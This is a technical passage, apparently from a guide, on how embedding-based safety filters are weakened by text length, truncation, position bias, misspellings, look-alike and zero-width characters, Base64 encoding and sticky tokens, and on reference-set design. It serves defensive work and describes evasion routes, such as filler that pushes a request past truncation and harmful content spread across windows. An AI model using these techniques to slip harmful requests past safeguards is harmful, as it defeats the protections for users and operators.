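Gao and colleagues derived how far averaging moves a text's embedding away from its sentences. Suppose a text has k sentences whose embeddings v₁ to v_k have length 1, and the text's embedding is their average, μ. The cosine of sentence i with the text is vᵢ · μ / ‖μ‖. Because the sentence embeddings add up to kμ, the average of these cosines is

(1/k) · (kμ · μ) / ‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖

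The squared length of μ is the sum of all the dot products between sentences, divided by k². Each of the k sentences has a dot product of 1 with itself. The other k(k − 1) products have some average c, which is the average cosine between different sentences. So

average cosine of a sentence with the text = ‖μ‖ = √[(1 + (k − 1)c) / k]

If all the sentences mean the same thing, c is 1 and the text's embedding matches each of them perfectly. If their embeddings are mutually orthogonal, c is 0 and the cosine between the text and each sentence is 1/√k, which is 0.5 for four sentences and 0.32 for ten. A harmful sentence that would score 1.0 against an identical reference scores only 0.32 when nine unrelated sentences surround it.

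The theorem gives an average over all the sentences, and a single harmful sentence can have a cosine with the text far below that average. Suppose nine harmless sentences on one subject have cosines of 0.5 with one another, and a harmful tenth sentence is orthogonal to all of them. The average cosine with the text is 0.68, but it is 0.74 for each harmless sentence and 0.15 for the harmful one. Because the harmless sentences reinforce one another, a stray sentence is harder to detect in a coherent document than in one made up of unrelated sentences.

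Real embeddings are seldom orthogonal, because of anisotropy. Suppose that any two different sentences have a cosine of 0.5, and compare a reference identical to one of the text's sentences with an unrelated reference:

| Sentences in the text | Score against the identical reference | Score against an unrelated reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
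| 50 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At ten sentences, a score of 0.74 is only 0.07 above the score for an unrelated reference, though it may look high on its own. Averaging has caused drift as well as dilution, since the unrelated score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while the similarity of the individual sentences stays the same.

### How well the theorem fits real models

No current model works exactly like this. Mean pooling averages tokens rather than sentences, so a long sentence counts for more than a short one. Each token's vector also contains information from other sentences, so a sentence has a different embedding inside a text than it has alone. Models that use a summary token give their tokens unequal weights and pass the result through further layers. Gao and colleagues treat all this as a weighted average and acknowledge that it is a simplification.

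The researchers then tested the prediction on texts that the models had embedded whole. Each text joined ten sentences, taken consecutively from one document, from scattered places in one document, or at random from the whole collection. Texts with more varied sentences reliably had embeddings that were further, on average, from those sentences, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across five models and five collections.

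A rank correlation confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. Gao and colleagues chose it because the distances differ so much between models. A builder can therefore use the theorem to predict that mixed content will weaken a match, but has to measure whether a particular ten-sentence text scores 0.32 or 0.6.

### Smoothing or mixed content

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) offers a different explanation of why long texts have similar embeddings. A transformer's attention mechanism updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Averaging reduces differences, as when 1, 5 and 3 all become 3. According to this account, the effect gets stronger as the text gets longer, so the embeddings of long texts become more alike even when their content differs.

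Repeating a text can separate the two explanations. Ten copies of a sentence have the same average as one copy, so plain averaging would leave the embedding unchanged. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, found that repetition changed it substantially. They trained a small model, MiniLM, on pairs of questions that were nearly all under 30 tokens long. The cosine between "What is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when they repeated each question 100 times.

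Before this training, the same model showed the opposite pattern, with lower cosines after repetition. Xiao and colleagues concluded that contrastive training spreads embeddings evenly only for texts within the range of lengths in the training data. A model that accepts 32,000 tokens may therefore still give poorly separated embeddings at that length.

Gao and colleagues lengthened each sentence in a collection by repeating it, by adding the sentences that followed it, or by adding random sentences. Repeating each sentence ten times brought the texts' embeddings somewhat closer together. On scientific abstracts embedded with bge-large, adding random sentences had about three times the effect of repetition, and adding the following sentences had an effect in between.

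They also checked whether a search for the original sentence still found the text made from it. When the sentence was simply repeated, the search found the text 98% to 100% of the time in three models. When consecutive sentences were added, the figure for bge-large on the abstracts fell to 72% for two-sentence texts and 42% for ten-sentence texts. With random sentences, it fell to 72% and 57%. This measure exaggerates the damage, because each sentence occurs in about ten of the longer texts and only one of them counts as a correct result. At ten sentences, adding consecutive sentences lowered the figure more than adding random ones, which doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' statement that random mixing always does the most harm.

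These experiments show that both explanations are partly right. Length alone moves embeddings, which plain averaging can't explain, but mixed content moves them more and causes most of the harm to matching. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found that mixed content also had the larger effect on trained detectors, which lost far more recall when harmless text surrounded a harmful passage than when copies of the passage filled the same space. None of these results show how much attention contributes to the effect of mixed content, because Gao and colleagues varied the texts but did not change the models' attention. This matters little for a filter, since splitting the text reduces the effects of both length and mixed content.

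### Truncation and position bias

Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and many libraries drop the excess without warning. The widely used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 keeps 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words. A harmful request that begins after that point has no effect on the score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that keeping the end of a text instead just leaves the beginning unchecked. In either case, an attacker can use harmless filler to push a request outside the part that is kept.

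Truncation can look harmless in a test if the harmful content runs through the whole prompt. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied a filter that compares each input with 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples and scores it by the labels of its 13 nearest neighbours. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens from Aegis 2.0, a content-safety dataset, the version with MiniLM embeddings reached an AUC of 0.785 using only the first 256 tokens. The harmful subject ran throughout these prompts, so the first, middle and last 256 tokens gave similar AUCs (0.83, 0.83 and 0.81) in one of the two test sets. The result would have been very different if the harm had been confined to one late paragraph, which the filter would not have read.

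Even when a text fits within the limit, some parts affect its embedding more than others. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) tested eight models by inserting irrelevant text into documents. Inserting it at the beginning lowered the cosine with the original document by up to 12.3% more than inserting it at the end. Removing text also lowered the cosine most when the text came from the beginning.

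*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between whole texts and their parts. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the cosine on one dataset was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. On another dataset, it was 0.90 for the beginning, 0.74 for the middle and 0.78 for the end. The beginning may score higher partly because writers often put their main point first. The study of eight models used a regression to try to separate writing habits from the models' bias, and still found that later sentences had less influence.

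*Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists the proposed causes of positional bias as contrastive training on documents that open with their key points and truncation of the training data. Whatever the cause, harmless text weakens the match more when it comes before a harmful request than when it comes after.

### Scoring in windows

The usual remedy for dilution, truncation and position bias is to score a long text in pieces:

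1. Cut the input into windows of W tokens, starting a new window every S tokens, with S smaller than W so that neighbouring windows overlap.
2. Embed each window separately.
3. Compute each window's highest cosine with the reference set.
4. Keep the highest score of any window and compare it with the threshold.

Any passage no longer than the overlap, which is W − S tokens, lies entirely within at least one window. Ronchetti used windows of about 256 tokens with an overlap of 64, so S was about 192 and every passage of up to 64 tokens stayed whole. An overlap of 128 would keep passages of up to 128 tokens whole, and nearly every passage would start in the first half of some window, where position bias does less harm, but it would require about 50% more windows.

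Shorter windows reduce dilution but can separate a request from the context that makes it harmful. Chen and colleagues tested six trained detectors with windows of 64, 128, 256 and 512 words, flagging a text if the detector flagged any window. They found that the best size depended on the input's length. With the window size adjusted to the input, average recall rose from 65% to 81% on attacks that bury a harmful instruction in harmless text. Detectors that already performed well on long texts barely improved.

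The evidence for similarity filters is more mixed. On the long Aegis prompts, Ronchetti raised the AUC from 0.722 to 0.828 for a filter that compares a language model's hidden states. The language model processed each prompt once, and the filter took its hidden state after every 256 tokens, so each state also reflected the earlier text, unlike a true window. For sentence embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, true windows raised the AUC only from 0.847 to 0.853. The harm in these prompts was seldom confined to one place, so there was little dilution for windows to reduce. The filter also compared the 256-token windows with references made from prompts of more than 512 tokens, and this mismatch may have reduced the gain.

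A builder can also cut a text where the subject changes. Gao and colleagues embed every sentence and start a new piece when the next sentence would make the current one too varied. They measure variety by multiplying the sum of the distances between consecutive sentences by the average distance between all sentences in the piece. On scientific abstracts, with pieces of about three sentences, they found 62% of the paragraph breaks this way, compared with 33% using pieces of fixed size. They didn't test the method on harmful content. Since the method already embeds every sentence, a filter could also score the sentences directly and use the larger pieces for context.

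### The cost in false positives

Each extra window is another chance for a harmless text to be blocked by mistake. If a filter wrongly blocks a share p of harmless windows, and the errors in a document's n windows are independent, the share of harmless documents it blocks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, this gives:

| Windows in the document | Harmless documents blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
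| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |

With Ronchetti's window settings, a document of about 9,700 tokens has 50 windows. To keep the document's false-positive rate at 0.1%, the builder would have to lower the rate per window to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000. This requires a higher threshold, so the classifier will miss more harmful windows.

Errors in neighbouring windows are not independent, because the windows share text and usually a subject. A chemistry textbook may trigger the filter in thirty windows and a novel in none. This clustering lowers the share of documents blocked, which for 50 windows could be from 0.1% to 5%. The formula is good for planning, but the builder should measure the real rate by running whole harmless documents through the filter.

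Averaging the two highest window scores makes the filter less sensitive to a single odd window. In Ronchetti's hidden-state version, this gave an AUC of 0.828 on long prompts, compared with 0.815 for the maximum. But averaging also partly restores dilution. A document with one harmful window at 0.90 and the rest at 0.50 scores 0.70, which is lower than the 0.73 for a harmless document whose top two windows score 0.74 and 0.72. The maximum ranks these two documents correctly, and it is the safer choice when a single short passage can do serious harm.

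### Harm spread across windows

Checking a long text one window at a time misses harmful content that is spread out so that no single window looks harmful. Someone could ask for the ingredients of a dangerous mixture on the first page, the quantities on the tenth and the procedure on the last, with ordinary text in between. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes such attacks and recommends using overlapping windows and flagging the input if any window is unsafe. But that rule can't catch a text if every window looks safe, however much the windows overlap.

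Chen and colleagues reached 100% recall on another long attack, which fills the prompt with many examples of a chatbot giving harmful answers. This is not evidence to the contrary, because individual windows of that attack contain harmful content on their own.

Scoring the text at several sizes helps somewhat. A filter might score windows of 256 and 1,024 tokens as well as the whole text, with a separate threshold for each size. Chen and colleagues similarly run the detector on the whole text first and keep any unsafe verdict, whatever the window results. A larger window can bring the parts of a request together, but it also dilutes them with other text, and cosine similarity does not measure what they mean together. To stop requests whose parts are spread across a long text, a filter needs another component that reads the whole text.

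### Matching references to length

References should be about as long as the texts or windows that the filter compares with them. To test this, Ronchetti used two sets of examples, one of prompts up to 256 tokens and one of prompts over 512, and chose between them by the length of the input. On the long Aegis prompts, the AUC rose from 0.554 to 0.722 for hidden states and from 0.785 to 0.894 for MiniLM embeddings. Long prompts may also differ from short ones in subject and style, so length may not account for the whole gain.

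For the embeddings, a single set of 100 examples, both short and long, worked as well as two separate sets totalling 200 examples, with an AUC of 0.895. The combined set worked less well for the hidden states, which the filter standardises using the average of the whole set. It also made the complete filter slightly worse on short prompts.

If the filter scores windows, the references should have the length of a window. Storing a long harmful document as a single embedding dilutes the harmful content, but storing all its windows adds harmless passages to the reference set, and the filter will then block texts that resemble them. Someone has to pick out the windows that contain the harm.

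### A length-matched check

A filter's owner can adapt Liu and Shu's placebo to find out how much of the filter's apparent success comes from length:

1. Record the filter's recall on a set of harmful texts and its false-positive rate on ordinary harmless ones.
2. For each harmful text, draw a random harmless text whose word count is within 5% of it.
3. Run these length-matched harmless texts through the filter and record how many it blocks.
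4. Sort all the texts into length bands, such as up to 64 tokens, 65 to 256, 257 to 1,000 and over 1,000, and compute recall, the false-positive rate and AUC within each band.
5. Cut a few hundred long harmless texts to 10, 40, 150 and 600 words and plot their average score at each length.

Suppose a filter blocks 70% of harmful texts and 2% of ordinary harmless texts, but 31% of harmless texts matched to the harmful ones in length. The gap between the rates for harmful and harmless texts shrinks from 68 percentage points to 39 when length is matched, so about two-fifths of the apparent separation came from length or something that goes with it, such as the style of long documents. The cut texts in step 5 help to distinguish the effect of length from these other effects, because they keep the same authors and largely the same subjects at every length.

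The repair depends on the AUC within each length band. If scores rise with length but the AUC is good in every band, a separate threshold for each band is enough. If the AUC is good for short texts but poor for long ones, the owner should try scoring long texts in windows and using length-matched references. If the AUC is poor in every band, the classifier was separating texts mostly by length, and the owner should reconsider the choice of embedding model.

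## Handling unusual tokens, misspellings and encoded text

Cosine scores also depend on how a text is spelled and encoded. A misspelling or a look-alike letter changes the tokens the embedding model receives, and a few unusual tokens distort the score of almost any text that contains them. Cleaning the text before embedding it undoes some of these effects, but every cleaning step can damage legitimate text.

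### How one word becomes several tokens

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries in many English embedding models and 250,000 in some multilingual ones. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. "Poison" might be one token, while "posion" becomes "pos" and "ion".

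Splitting a word changes the pooled embedding in two ways. The pieces have different vectors from the whole word, and because several pieces replace one token, they take up a larger share of the average. Suppose a text has three tokens with the vectors (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and the first is the word that signals harm. Their average points along (4, 2). If a typo splits that word into three pieces with the vector (1, 1) each, the average points along (3, 5), and the cosine between the two versions is 0.84.

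A transformer can often infer a misspelt word from the surrounding words, but the typo still changes its hidden states. In a language model tested in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a one-character typo increased the number of tokens by only 8% on average, but the final hidden states of the clean and misspelt prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.857. That may be a large change, since hidden states often have high cosine similarity even for unrelated texts.

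Look-alike letters also change how a word is tokenized. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but has a different character code, so a word no longer matches its usual token when one replaces the other. Even correctly spelled words may break into single characters or bytes if their script was rare in the text used to train the tokenizer.

*TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to handle typos worse than those that always use smaller pieces. Splitting a correctly spelled word can also make similarity estimates worse. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found this for words with a single meaning and for verbs with several.

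### What misspellings cost

How much a misspelling harms search results depends heavily on the model. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) misspelt one keyword in each search query and measured the drop in result quality. On MS MARCO, a collection of web searches that average six words, quality fell by about 42% for Contriever, an older model, and 17% for BGE-M3. It fell by 6% to 12% for three newer models built on large language models, including Qwen3-Embedding. Two others, tuned for searches requiring reasoning, lost about 27%, so a recent design does not guarantee robustness.

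In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) made heavier changes to news articles, laws and biomedical papers. They made three altered copies of each document: one with random capitals, one without every tenth character, and one with digits in place of the letters e, i, a and o. They also made copies with the sentences or words shuffled. A robust model should rate the three altered copies as most similar to the original, followed by a summary of the document and then the shuffled copies.

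The robustness score is the average share of documents that meet each of these three conditions. It ranged from 0.319 for Google's gemini-embedding-001 to 0.011 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An average of 0.011 means that none of the three shares can be above 4%, so the OpenAI model gave some altered copy a cosine no higher than the summary's for at least 96% of the documents.

### Sticky tokens

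Some tokens distort cosines even when the text around them is clean. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, call a token sticky if repeatedly inserting it into a sentence moves that sentence's cosine with any other sentence close to a typical value, u. They compute u by embedding every token in the vocabulary as a text of its own and averaging the cosines of all pairs. A token t is sticky if, for all sentences s₁ and s₂,

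|cos(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

wherever the copies go. They used eight copies and set the tolerance ε separately for each model. For bge-base-en-v1.5, u is 0.525 and ε is 0.165, so a sticky token leaves the cosine between 0.36 and 0.69.

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so their detector narrows the search in four steps:

1. Keep only sentence pairs whose cosine is below u.
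2. Discard tokens that do not decode to valid text or that the tokenizer never produces from text.
3. Insert each remaining token into one sentence of five sample pairs, at the start, at the end and at random positions. Score the token by how much and how often it raises the cosine, and shortlist the top 2%.
4. Test the shortlist on all the pairs from step 1 and keep the tokens that meet the definition.

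The score in step 3 is

(M⁺ + αF⁺) / (M⁻ + βF⁻ + cos(s₁, t) + γ)

where M⁺ and M⁻ are the total rises and falls in cosine, F⁺ and F⁻ are the shares of pairs that rise and fall, and α, β and γ are small constants. The term cos(s₁, t) lowers the score of a token that raises the cosine merely because its meaning is close to the other sentence.

The detector found 868 sticky tokens in 40 model checkpoints. The number in each checkpoint ranged from 2 to 103, with no consistent relation to the size of the model or its vocabulary. About 7% were control markers, such as end-of-text markers, or similar special entries. About 22% contained characters outside the English alphabet, often as fragments of words in other languages. Some were reserved entries that training never used, but others were ordinary English words.

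To measure the damage, Chen and colleagues added either sticky tokens or randomly chosen ones to benchmark texts, up to 10% of each text's length. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model and task | Original text | Random tokens added | Sticky tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-base, search (NFCorpus) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 13.7 |
| sentence-t5-base, search (SciFact) | 45.8 | 44.6 | 26.8 |
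| sentence-t5-base, clustering (Biorxiv) | 23.1 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, search (SciFact) | 79.6 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5, search (SciFact) | 73.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2, clustering (Twenty Newsgroups) | 50.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 |

Sticky tokens halved one search score for sentence-t5-base, but for some popular models they did no more harm than random tokens. Across five models, search and clustering scores averaged only 2.2 points lower with sticky tokens than with random ones. The tests used repeated insertions, so a single sticky token in a long text probably matters much less.

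The cause is uncertain. In sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens received unusually large attention weights, and the difference from ordinary tokens grew in the later layers. Chen and colleagues conjecture that these tokens pull the embedding towards the direction that all texts share.

### Why a sticky token can push a score either way

Because a sticky token pulls cosines towards u, it raises low scores and lowers high ones. Suppose that, with bge-base-en-v1.5, several copies of a sticky token move every score four-fifths of the way to 0.53:

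| Input | Score before | Score after | Decision at 0.75 | Decision at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.60 | Blocked, then let through | Blocked both times |
| Harmless | 0.45 | 0.51 | Let through both times | Let through, then blocked |

Sticky tokens pull a pair's cosine toward u, the average cosine between single tokens. With a threshold above u, they can therefore make a filter miss harmful inputs but not block harmless ones, and with a threshold below u, the reverse. Misses are more likely, because most filters need a threshold well above the typical cosine. But real texts can have a lower average cosine than single tokens, so a threshold that looks high for ordinary traffic may still be below u. There is also stronger evidence that sticky tokens raise scores than that they lower them, because the detector tests only pairs that start below u.

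### Word frequency

A word's frequency can also affect its cosines. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of sentences that used the same word in the same sense or in different ones. They counted the senses as the same when BERT's two vectors for the word had a cosine above 0.8. Among the 10% of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54%, but the cosine was above 0.8 in only 25%. Frequent words still had lower cosines after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of meanings.

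A likely reason is that BERT spreads the vectors of a frequent word over a larger region. A simple correction, adding word frequency to a formula that predicted human ratings, raised the share of variation it explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current sentence-embedding models. The closest later result is in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025), which replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. Replacing a rare token moved the embedding further than replacing a common one. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since rare words often carry more of a sentence's meaning. In a filter, one rare word shared by a harmless input and a reference could therefore strongly affect the score.

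### Unicode normalisation

The first defence is to give equivalent characters the same code. In Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent. A mild form of normalisation, NFC, encodes both versions the same way. A stronger form, NFKC, also turns full-width letters, bold mathematical letters and joined letters into plain ones.

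The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text because NFKC loses information. NFKC turns superscripts into ordinary digits and fractions into separate numbers (Unicode Consortium, *Unicode Normalization Forms*, 2020), so "10⁹" becomes "109" and "1¼" becomes "11/4". These changes could matter in a question about a dose. NFKC can also expand one character into 18, so the filter should check the input's length after normalising.

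Neither form changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a", because they are different letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, therefore adds a table of look-alikes. A bigger table is not necessarily better. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cleaned altered texts for nine such detectors with a table of 47 pairs and with Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 mappings to basic Latin characters:

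| | 47 pairs | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 62% | 98% |
| Unaltered documents rewritten | 3% | 15% |
| Detection after cleaning, compared with unaltered text | 86% to 104% | 80% to 105% |
| Detectors with more false positives on unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025), the standard that contains the full list of look-alikes, is presented as a way to detect possible security problems. The blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, likewise argues for using look-alike tables to flag text and NFKC to normalise it. Replacing look-alikes everywhere would corrupt real Russian or Greek. The Russian word "сосна" (pine), for example, would become a mixture of Latin letters and one Cyrillic letter. Replacing them only inside words that already mix alphabets avoids most of this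 damage.

The operator has to clean the stored references in the same way and embed them again. If a cleaning step loses information, the filter can score both the original and the cleaned text and keep the higher score. This doubles the computation and will block some more harmless inputs.

### Invisible characters

Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen but can split every word into unfamiliar tokens. By removing them, Shill and Nandi restored 97% of the affected documents exactly, and all nine detectors returned to their original performance. Replacing each run of spaces with a single space restored 90% to 100% of detection on texts with extra spaces.

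The simplest rule, which *DeBERTa-ConPara* uses, is to delete every character that Unicode classes as a format character. But Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control how letters join, and some emoji use them to combine symbols. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found that only 130 were invisible and didn't change the layout. The others include a visible Arabic number sign and marks that reverse the direction of text. Control characters include tabs and line breaks, which the filter should replace with spaces so that words don't run together.

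*DeBERTa-ConPara* also strips accents, which is risky outside English. In Spanish, it turns "años" (years) into "anos" (anuses), so a question about someone's age could score as similar to explicit references.

### Encoded passages

Encodings such as Base64 turn text into strings that a program can easily decode. For example, "bake bread" becomes "YmFrZSBicmVhZA==", which a tokenizer splits into fragments unrelated to baking. The embedding may then show that the input is encoded but not what it is about. The remedy is to find such passages and decode them before scoring, which improved detection in *Reflex-Guard*.

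The classifier should remove invisible characters before decoding, because even one inside an encoded string can make the string undecodable. It should then clean the decoded text in the same way and embed it separately, since embedding it with the surrounding text would dilute it.

The main danger is decoding text that was never encoded. The word "test" is valid Base64, for example, but decodes to meaningless bytes. The filter should therefore keep the original text and use a decoded version only if it is readable. Legitimate inputs also contain encoded images, keys and web addresses, so the operator needs limits on length and on how many layers to decode.

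### Language coverage

Cleaning the text doesn't help if the embedding model has hardly seen the language. As a quick test, the builder can translate the same hundred texts into each language that users write in and compare the token counts. If one language needs four times as many tokens as English, the tokenizer is probably splitting its words into small pieces, and its texts will reach the model's length limit sooner. A low token count doesn't guarantee good embeddings, so the builder should also check whether translated harmful prompts still score above harmless ones.

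Switching to a multilingual model can help, but it may do worse in English and have sticky tokens of its own. Chen and colleagues found 31 sticky tokens, across seven scripts, in e5-mistral-7b-instruct. Translating every input into English avoids changing the model but can lose slang and double meanings. Blocking unsupported languages would shut out legitimate users, so it is better to send inputs in those languages to another safety component.

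### Scanning the vocabulary

A builder can run the sticky-token detector on a model before using the model. For sentence-t5-base, the scan took 2.5 hours and was 92% accurate when judged against a more thorough scan that took 4.9 hours. The thorough scan takes about 25 hours for a model with seven billion parameters. The detector needs the model's vocabulary, so it is hard to use on commercial embedding services.

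Methods for finding glitch tokens, which cause erratic output in language models, don't transfer easily to embedding models. The usual tests ask the model to repeat a token, spell it or count its characters, according to *GlitchPatch* (2026). An embedding model can't do these tasks because it returns only a vector. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) recounts that the first known glitch tokens clustered near the centre of the space of token vectors. A builder could therefore use a simpler check, listing the tokens nearest the average vector and testing those first, though sticky tokens may not be there.

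Deleting every flagged token from users' texts would remove ordinary words. Chen and colleagues suggest removing suspect entries from the vocabulary before fine-tuning, or masking them when they appear, but they tested neither. A more cautious rule is to send inputs that repeat a flagged token many times to another component, although this will also catch some harmless repetitive texts, such as tables and song lyrics. Control markers are easier to handle because operators can set many tokenizers to treat markers typed by users as plain text.

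### Testing the cleaning steps

Most of these measurements come from search, similarity ratings or the detection of AI-written text. A safety filter handles different texts and uses a fixed threshold, so a 42% loss in search quality does not imply a 42% loss in recall. PIDS-Bench, a benchmark for safety detectors, tests altered characters, but a builder still needs results for the filter's own model and reference texts.

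The builder can take a few hundred harmful and harmless test prompts and make copies that are misspelt, encoded or translated, or that contain look-alike or zero-width characters. Both groups need altering because the same changes can also raise the scores of harmless texts. The builder should then switch on one cleaning step at a time and record recall and the false-positive rate at the filter's actual threshold. The harmless set should include formulas, code, names and ordinary writing in every supported language, since the cleaning steps are most likely to damage these.

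## Building the reference set and finding its hubs

After settling the embedding model and the cleaning steps, the builder has to choose which examples to store. The reference set needs examples of every kind of harm the filter should stop. It should also be free of hubs, which are items among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, because a hub can make the filter block unrelated, harmless inputs.

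### Covering the harms

A similarity filter can't reliably block a kind of harm that none of its references resemble, which is why the Stable Diffusion checker let violent images through. A builder should start from a written list of harms and collect examples of each that match the lengths and languages of what users write.

Some kinds of harm, such as disinformation, need many more reference examples than others because their prompts have little in common. To check whether a category has enough references, the builder can hold out a fifth of its examples and measure how many of them the rest catch at the planned threshold. Suppose 50 references catch 90% of the held-out privacy prompts but only 35% of the disinformation prompts, and 200 references catch only 38% of the disinformation prompts. Adding more similar examples would then help little, and disinformation would need a different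 component.

The builder should hold out whole families of examples. Many jailbreak prompts share a template and differ only in the request pasted into it, so a random split puts near-copies in both the reference set and the held-out set and makes coverage look better than it is.

### Duplicates, averages and harmless references

Under the nearest-example rule, a second copy of a reference never changes a score, but copies do matter in filters that average or vote. If 80 of 100 references come from one template, the centroid of all 100 mostly represents that template. In a filter like Ronchetti's, which uses the labels of the 13 nearest neighbours, 13 copies of one example can decide the result. Near-copies are usually safe to delete. If two references have a cosine similarity of 0.97, an input that scores 0.80 against one will typically score about 0.78 against the other, though it could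 score as low as 0.63.

Replacing a group of references with their average generally raises cosines, including those of harmless inputs. Suppose ten unit-length references have cosines of 0.5 with one another, and a harmless input has a cosine of 0.30 with each. Their average has a length of 0.74, so the input's cosine with it is 0.30 / 0.74 = 0.40. An averaged reference therefore needs its own threshold, and single examples are the better default when the filter can handle the extra comparisons.

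Harmless references let the filter compare the two sides. A simple rule subtracts the closest harmless match from the closest harmful one:

block if (largest cosine with a harmful reference) − (largest cosine with a harmless reference) > δ

Suppose a victim's question about phone tracking scores 0.83 against a stored stalking request, while a reworded stalking request scores only 0.74. No threshold on the harmful score alone can block the stalking request and allow the victim's question. If their closest harmless references score 0.88 and 0.66, subtracting the harmless score from the harmful score gives −0.05 for the question and +0.08 for the request, so a threshold δ of 0 classifies both correctly. The most useful harmless references are those that closely resemble harmful ones and inputs that the filter has wrongly blocked.

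Adding a harmless reference can only lower this score, so a badly chosen one makes the classifier miss harmful texts. A vague text such as "Can you help me with this?" might have a cosine of 0.75 with nearly everything and cancel every harmful match below that. The builder therefore has to look for hubs among both the harmful and the harmless references.

### Counting neighbours

*Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gave the standard definition of a hub. For a collection of items and a chosen k, often 10, N_k(x) is the number of other items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Hubs are items with a high N_k, and anti-hubs are items with an N_k at or near zero. The average of N_k over the collection is always k, so a hub's high count means lower counts elsewhere.

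The skewness of the counts summarises how lopsided they are:

skewness = average of (N_k − m)³ / σ³

where m is the mean count and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that, among five texts and with k = 1, text A is the nearest neighbour of the other four and text B is the nearest neighbour of A. The counts are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.55. The cubed deviations average 4.8, and dividing by 1.55³ gives a skewness of 1.3. Symmetrical counts give 0. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, regard a skewness of 3 as already high and call an item a hub if its count is at least 100 when k is 10.

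A few extreme items can dominate the skewness, but the Robin Hood score is less sensitive to them. It is the sum of each count's distance from k, divided by 2k(n − 1), where n is the number of items. It is 0 when all counts are equal and rises towards 1 as they become more unequal. The five texts above score 6 / 8 = 0.75.

### Why hubs arise

An item near the average of the data is, on average, closer to everything else. If μ is the average of a collection and V is the average squared distance of its items from μ, then

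average squared distance from x to the items = ‖x − μ‖² + V

In two or three dimensions this advantage matters little, because most items have a neighbour very close by. In high dimensions, the distances from one item to all the others are nearly equal, so a small advantage puts an item on many neighbour lists. When Nielsen and colleagues drew random points from a normal distribution in 300 dimensions, no two points were closer than 20, and most distances were around 25.

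For such data, V is about 300 and a typical point is 17.3 from the average, which puts it about √600 = 24.5 from the other points. A point 16 from the average is about √556 = 23.6 from the others. The difference of 0.9 is as large as the standard deviation of the distances from a typical point, so the point nearer the average is closer to the others than many points are.

Radovanović and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. In their simulations with 10,000 normally distributed points, the skewness was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same trend for skewness and for a standard measure of inequality. The effect depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary. Across 50 real datasets, skewness had a rank correlation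 of 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates in the vectors. Shortening the embeddings is therefore not an easy way to reduce the skewness.

Scaling every vector to length 1 looks like a cure, because it puts all the items at the same distance from the origin. But hubs depend on the distance from the average, and for unit vectors

‖x − μ‖² = 1 − 2(x · μ) + ‖μ‖²

This is the same for every item only if μ is zero. Nielsen and Hansen (2023) simulated both cases in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*. For normal data centred on zero in 768 dimensions, scaling to unit length cut the skewness of the counts from 11.6 to 0.4. When the data were off-centre, the counts stayed skewed after scaling, but centring the data before scaling removed the skew. Embeddings with strong anisotropy are far off-centre, so having unit length does little to prevent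 skewed counts.

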